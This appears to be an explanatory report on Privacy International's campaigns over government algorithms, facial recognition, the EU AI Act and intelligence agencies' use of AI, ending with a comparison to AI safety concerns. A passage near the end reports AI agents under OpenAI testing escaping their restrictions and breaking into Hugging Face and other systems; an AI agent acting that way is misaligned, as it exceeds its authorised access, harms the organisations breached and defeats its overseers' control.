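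Pirlot de Corbion also raised the government's plan to have algorithms scan millions of bank accounts, which Parliament approved in late 2025. Banks look for signs that an account holder may not be entitled to a benefit, such as savings above the limit, and report what they find to the DWP. Ministers say that fraud and error cost billions of pounds a year and that the department's staff, not the software, will decide what to do about a report. Their case is reasonable, because savings are directly relevant to a means-tested benefit and a claimant who hides them is hard to catch any other way.

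PI doesn't deny that fraud exists, but it asks whether a new use of old data is necessary, proportionate and lawful. It wants safeguards at every stage, from collecting the data to acting on the result. Banks have to scan the accounts of a great many people whom nobody suspects in order to find the few who have broken the rules. This resembles live facial recognition, although a bank balance is better evidence of entitlement to a benefit than a face in a crowd is of crime.

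PI's claims about the Home Office are more tentative. Pirlot de Corbion said that the department had "seemingly" used algorithms in deciding whom to detain, deport or tag with a GPS device that tracks them day and night. PI has raised the matter with the ICO. PI also used freedom of information requests to obtain documents about one tool, Identify and Prioritise Immigration Cases, which takes in details including a person's ethnicity, health and criminal convictions, and recommends which cases officials should pursue. An official makes the decision but must give written reasons only for rejecting a recommendation, so a busy caseworker has an incentive to accept it. The documents don't show how often caseworkers reject recommendations, or how many people the Home Office has detained or tagged because of one.

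The people affected are also badly placed to find out. Privacy International's *An Arsenal of Surveillance* (2026) describes a dozen technologies that governments use on migrants, from drones and facial recognition to language recognition software and scans of bones and teeth. It draws partly on PI's 2022 survey of immigration lawyers, advocates and organisers. They see cases that officials never publish, but they mostly meet migrants who are already in trouble. Some of these tools have also changed a good deal since the survey.

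Hosein's colleagues have usually spoken for PI on these matters, West on Clearview and Pirlot de Corbion in Parliament. Hosein came closest to discussing the immigration tools in his 2018 article on aid, where he feared that officials would consult a refugee's data instead of asking her about herself. Much the same thing happens if a caseworker accepts a tool's recommendation without speaking to the person concerned.

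### Military suppliers and authoritarian uses

Governments buy many of these systems from private companies, some of which also supply armies. Clearview markets its database to the military and intelligence services as well as the police. Pirlot de Corbion asked the committee what Palantir, an American data company with large defence contracts, does with the patient data it handles for the National Health Service. She also pointed out that Israel's defence ministry had used big technology companies to store large amounts of data on Palestinians, and had used AI on that data.

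*Blurring the Line*, by Privacy International (PI), argues that large technology firms and defence companies are building a new generation of systems for both military and civilian use, and that these bring constant monitoring and biased predictions into everyday life. PI calls this the militarisation of technology. An army has reasons to watch everyone in a war zone that a city council doesn't have in a shopping centre, and PI fears that civilian buyers of these systems will start watching everyone too. But a military origin proves little by itself, since satellite navigation also began as a military system and most people are glad to have it on their phones. PI's argument is more convincing about particular contracts, where one can ask what data the supplier receives and whether anyone outside the company can check how it uses that data.

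Privacy International's *The 'Authoritarian Use of Technology'* (October 2026) brings together much of its work on policing, including facial recognition, phone data extraction, spyware, social media monitoring and mass interception of communications. PI coined the phrase in the title for uses of technology that undermine democracy or the rule of law, or that make surveillance of a community seem normal. It applies the phrase to democracies as well as dictatorships, even when the use is legal.

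The facial recognition chapter has case studies of Brazil, Israel and the Occupied Palestinian Territories, and the UK, which gets the most space. In an EDRi article about the report, *New report documents authoritarian use of technology across the globe*, PI says that governments use facial recognition to identify and track protesters, sometimes secretly, and that some have banned face coverings at protests to make this easier. Such a ban is strong evidence for PI's view that anonymity is at stake, because it removes a protester's defence against the cameras.

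The report collects examples, which limits what it can establish. On the web page that introduces it, *Global Report on the Authoritarian use of Technology*, Privacy International (PI) claims to show a "wider emerging trend" as well as isolated cases. The examples show that abuses happen, including in democracies. To show a trend, PI would also need to count how often governments use these tools and how often they abuse them, this year and in earlier years. Governments publish very little of the information needed for such a count, and PI names their secrecy as one of the things that make authoritarian uses possible.

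## What do Hosein and Privacy International want from AI law?

PI has worked out much of what it wants from AI law while campaigning over the EU's AI Act, published in July 2024. The Act sorts uses of AI by the harm they could do. Most uses face no new rules, and some require only openness, such as telling people they are talking to a chatbot. High-risk uses include scoring exams, sorting job applications, deciding who gets a loan and identifying people from a distance by their faces. Developers of these systems must manage the risks, document how the systems work and make sure a person can oversee them. The European Commission's *AI Act* page lists nine banned practices, including social scoring, emotion recognition in workplaces and schools, and scraping the internet for faces to build a recognition database, as Clearview did. The Act also bans police from using live facial recognition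 in public places, except for purposes such as finding a missing child or preventing a terrorist attack.

Hosein's own contributions to this debate are hard to identify. PI signed joint statements as an organisation, its articles on AI law are unsigned, and Pirlot de Corbion gave its evidence to Parliament.

### What PI asked for in Europe

PI signed at least five joint statements on the EU AI Act between 2021 and 2025. According to Computer Weekly, it was one of 114 organisations that asked in November 2021 for a law putting fundamental rights first. A year later it joined more than 160 organisations in Statewatch's *The EU Artificial Intelligence Act must protect people on the move*. They wanted to ban software that predicts where migrants will try to cross a border, because guards could use the forecasts to stop people before they can ask for asylum. They also wanted to ban AI "lie detectors",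 which they considered pseudo-science, and automated profiling of travellers as security risks.

The most detailed demands came in September 2023, when 115 signatories including PI called in Amnesty International's *EU policymakers* for a complete ban on anyone using remote biometric identification in public places, live or from recordings. They also wanted the EU to ban predictive policing, stop companies exporting systems that it bans, and require police, border and security agencies to enter their high-risk systems in a public register.

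Once a city has installed the system, police can use it to look for anyone. That is a reason to refuse even exceptions that few people would object to, such as using cameras to find an abducted child. The demand for a register fits PI's experience with the benefits algorithm, because people can't challenge a system they have never heard of.

The final Act fell well short of this. In the #ProtectNotSurveil coalition's *A dangerous precedent* (2024), PI and its partners objected mainly to the separate, looser rules for police, border and security authorities. Police and border authorities only have to list their high-risk systems in a closed section of the register, which regulators can read but the public can't. The ban on emotion recognition doesn't cover borders. The EU's big migration databases, including the one that holds asylum seekers' fingerprints, have until 2030 to comply. European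 companies may still export systems that they can't sell in the EU.

The coalition also objected that governments could exempt almost anything from the Act by invoking national security, "in essence a blanket exemption". This slightly overstates the exemption, which covers systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. A police force that uses the same software to investigate burglaries must follow the Act. But each government largely decides for itself what its national security requires, and outsiders will rarely know enough to dispute it. CDT Europe (2024), a digital rights group that welcomed the Act's privacy protections, shared this concern.

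### Where the Act stands in late 2026

The bans have mostly applied since February 2025. The rules for high-risk uses were due in August 2026, but the EU has postponed them to 2 December 2027, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. National governments gave the change their final approval on 29 June, according to Cuatrecasas' *Council of the EU approves Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), and it came into force on 27 July, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*.

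One practical reason was that the European standards bodies missed their April and August 2025 deadlines for the technical standards that companies can follow to show they comply. They had finished only one of the standards by October 2026, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025) timeline, updated that month.

PI had opposed reopening the Act at all. In November 2025 it signed EDRi's *The EU must uphold hard-won protections for digital human rights* (2025), in which 133 organisations warned of "the biggest rollback of digital fundamental rights in EU history". They particularly feared that a company could secretly decide that its own system was not high-risk and so escape the rules. Under the final text, such companies must still register, though they have to disclose less, as AlgorithmWatch's *The AI Omnibus* acknowledges. The amendments also added a ban on AI that makes sexual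 images of people without their consent. PI was not among the nine groups behind AlgorithmWatch's analysis, and it does not seem to have published its own response to the final text.

The delay has also annoyed people who think the Act is too strict. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, argues that the Act overregulates and places excessive demands on high-risk systems, so postponing the rules only gives Brussels more time. A European Parliament (2026) briefing cites scholars who fear that compliance will slow innovation, including some who want the law to define transparency. PI could accept clearer definitions without giving up anything it asked for, but lighter duties for high-risk systems would weaken the protection it wants for benefit claimants and migrants.

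### Why the exemptions matter most

PI's strongest ruling on national security came from the EU Court of Justice in October 2020, in case C-623/17. British ministers had used a 1984 telecommunications law to make phone and internet companies give the intelligence agencies metadata about everyone's communications. The government argued that EU privacy law did not apply because the EU treaties leave national security to each member state. The judges disagreed because an order to hand over data makes a company process it, and EU law governs how communications companies process their customers' data. They ruled that a government may not order the indiscriminate transfer of everyone's data, even to protect national security.

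The victory had limits. In French and Belgian cases decided the same day, the court allowed governments facing a serious threat to make companies keep everyone's data for a limited time. Tech Policy Press' *When National Security Becomes a Shield for Evading AI Accountability* explains that a government must point to sufficiently concrete circumstances to do this. The ruling also did not cover what agencies do themselves without placing duties on companies. Britain's Brexit transition ended less than three months later.

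Still, the case helps to explain why PI dislikes the AI Act's exemption so much. PI won because the agencies got the data through a company, which EU law could bind. The AI Act's exemption applies whatever kind of organisation runs the system, so the Act covers neither the agency nor a private supplier whose system serves only national security, although data protection law may still bind the supplier. PI fought a similar loophole in the Clearview case.

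British law also has exemptions, which PI examined in its report *Artifical Intelligence Agencies* (3 November 2026). Freedom of information requests don't work on intelligence agencies, so PI relied on public statements and on assumptions drawn from other countries and from what AI tools can do.

| PI's claim about the UK agencies | Basis |
|---|---|
| They use AI to analyse huge amounts of data | Statements by the heads of GCHQ and MI6 |
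| They use it to summarise and to find key information | 2024 statement by the heads of the CIA and MI6 |
| Amazon contracted to host their data | Financial Times report, 2021 |
| A state fund for security technology, possibly including AI, has £330 million more to invest over four years | Government allocation, July 2025 |
| They analyse sentiment, map relationships, predict movements and identify targets | Inference from police forces, other countries and the abilities of the software |

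PI usually marks its inferences with the word "likely", but one sentence in *Artificial Intelligence Agencies*, a longer article that accompanied the report, states as fact that the agencies use software to analyse sentiment and identify targets. The inference is plausible, because such software exists and the agencies have good reason to want it. But it doesn't show how many people the agencies analyse this way, or how often the software is wrong about them.

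Privacy International (PI) wants stronger safeguards on intelligence agencies' use of AI and bans on some uses, especially in automated decision-making. In *What are the dangers of Intelligence Agencies using AI tools for surveillance?*, it argues that broad exemptions free the agencies from many data protection rules and that the Investigatory Powers Act 2016 has serious gaps on AI. These legal claims have a firmer basis than the rest of the report because anyone can read the statutes. Models also retain information they learn, so a rule that makes an agency delete a dataset, for example, achieves less if a model has already learned from it. PI also fears that agencies will move from investigating known threats to predicting unknown ones, which it compares to giving up spearfishing for trawling.

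Governments have good reasons for some of the secrecy. A suspect who knows which patterns the software looks for can avoid them, and a hostile state can exploit a weakness it knows about. Governments also have good reasons to want AI. In a study commissioned by GCHQ, RUSI, a defence think tank, found that AI can spot connections that human analysts would miss across large and varied datasets, though it accepted that this could raise new privacy concerns. Anderson (2023), in *Independent Review of the Investigatory Powers Act 2016*, conditionally supported lighter rules for bulk datasets in which people have little or no expectation of privacy. Parliament passed rules of this kind in 2024.

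That is a better reason to hide targets and methods than to hide the safeguards. An agency could say whether a person reviews every AI-generated lead, and this would not help any suspect to escape. Others also want more oversight. In an article on a 2025 event, Computer Weekly reported a warning that AI could bring far more people into an investigation than was possible before. Brian Leveson, the commissioner who oversees investigatory powers, said at the event that AI was transforming public authorities.

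### Binding rules for Britain

PI thinks Britain has regulated AI far too little. Privacy International (2025) wrote to the Joint Committee on Human Rights that in more than thirty years PI had never seen a technology deployed in the UK "with this level of abandon". It advised Parliament to treat AI like any other technology and expect it to comply with human rights law.

Pirlot de Corbion told the Joint Committee on Human Rights in October 2025 that ethical guidelines were not sufficient and that companies' self-regulation was ineffective. She called for a legally binding instrument based on human rights rather than on innovation and growth. She said it should cover companies as well as public bodies, and should include data that isn't personal, because AI can use such data to reveal things about individuals. She also wanted the government and its suppliers to disclose how they design and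 test AI systems, since PI's freedom of information requests had not produced this information.

The two pieces of evidence are slightly inconsistent, because if AI is a technology like any other, it shouldn't need its own law. The best reply is that the ordinary law has gaps and is getting weaker. Silkie Carlo of Big Brother Watch told the same hearing that the Data (Use and Access) Act had removed a general presumption against automated decisions with significant effects on people. She wanted something like the EU's AI Act. Javier Ruiz Diaz of Amnesty International was wary of giving everything to a single AI regulator, which would have to understand both facial recognition and benefits. He also cited the state of England's rivers as a reason not to expect too much of regulators. Pirlot de Corbion did not say who should enforce the law she wanted.

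She ended by warning that Britain could become irreversibly dependent on big technology companies. Privacy International returned to this in *From Big Oil to Big Algorithm*, which examines who controls the AI that governments buy for public services. A department that can't run its benefits system without one supplier has little leverage to insist on seeing how the software works.

### Company promises and military contracts

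Privacy International doesn't expect AI companies to fill the gap in the law voluntarily. It argued in *What does it mean when Big Tech goes to war?* (March 2026) that the companies' commitments to users' privacy were "proving impossible to honour" once they worked for armies and governments. OpenAI had just amended its contract with the US Department of War to rule out intentional domestic surveillance of Americans. Anthropic said it had resisted attempts to use its services for surveillance of Americans and for fully autonomous weapons, and the government declared the company a supply chain risk. American forces apparently still used its Claude model in a new offensive.

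This evidence doesn't justify the word "impossible". Anthropic's dispute shows that a company can refuse a government, though refusing may seriously harm the company. PI is more persuasive about what the promises leave out. A ban on domestic surveillance of Americans doesn't protect a ChatGPT user in Leeds or Nairobi, and the word "intentional" leaves even Americans' protection open to dispute. Users have no practical way to enforce a contract between a company and an army, and may never see its terms.

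PI wants the law to regulate how data brokers, companies that trade in personal information, accumulate and sell data. Governments can buy from brokers what they would otherwise need legal authority to collect, and AI can now piece the scattered records together. PI also wants to stop governments from using national security law to avoid questions about what they do with the data.

### How this compares with AI safety

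People who work on AI safety worry especially about loss of control, meaning that capable AI systems might pursue goals nobody intended and people might be unable to stop them. PI has been sceptical of this. In its 2025 evidence, it described AI as a domain full of "speculation, ambition, and science fiction", and called artificial general intelligence, usually taken to mean AI that matches people at most mental tasks, "poorly defined".

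In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their restrictions and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and of other organisations. (An AI agent pursues a goal by taking its own series of actions, such as running code or using accounts.) That October, Privacy International wrote in *When AI agents act outside their remit* that it was increasingly hard to dismiss the episode as a freak failure, and asked who should be accountable when an agent does something nobody authorised.

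If an AI agent breaks into a computer system, there might be nobody to prosecute under British criminal law, even where a human hacker would be put on trial. The Computer Misuse Act 1990 makes it an offence for a person to intentionally gain access to programs or data, knowing that the access is unauthorised. An agent is not a person in law, its developer may not have intended the break-in or known about it, and the customer who set the task may know even less. The victim could still sue the developer for negligence, but would have to show which precautions the developer should have taken, and the developer would hold most of the evidence.

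Safety researchers want many of the same remedies as PI. In *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (2024), Bengio, Hinton and colleagues called for controls on access to the most capable systems, legal liability for harms that developers could have foreseen and prevented, and outside auditors with deep access to the models. PI also wants legal accountability and outside scrutiny, and its concern about AI agents starts with how much they can access. An assistant that can open only its user's calendar can't leak her medical letters, whether a thief tricks it or it goes wrong by itself. Privacy campaigners and safety researchers can therefore agree on that limit even if they disagree about which danger is more likely.

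They disagree more about which harms should come first. Privacy International put surveillance ahead of an AI takeover in the headline of its 2024 article on chatbots. Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender and two colleagues made the case more sharply in 2023, in reply to an open letter calling for a pause in AI development. They argued that hypothetical risks were distracting people from harms that companies were already causing, such as exploiting workers and taking data on a mass scale. Ruiz Diaz told the parliamentary committee that treating AI as exceptional and unstoppable encourages people to set human rights aside. Bengio and colleagues, by contrast, complained that existing governance efforts barely address autonomous systems.

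Rules on personal data can't do much about some dangerous capabilities. A model can learn to find security flaws from code and technical manuals, and it would keep that skill even if its developer removed every name and address from the training data, so someone has to test for the skill itself. The AI Act allows for this by regulating general-purpose models according to their capabilities, in addition to regulating particular uses. But the joint statements that PI signed were mostly about uses.

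Testing for dangerous capabilities can also miss some harms, because a model that does exactly what it is told can still run a system of mass surveillance. PI and safety researchers may also want different things from the state. Bengio and colleagues want governments to know much more about what AI companies are building, while PI mainly objects that governments exempt themselves from scrutiny. But an intelligence agency that runs AI agents in secret ought to trouble both, since no outsider could check whom the agents were watching or whether they had stayed within their instructions.
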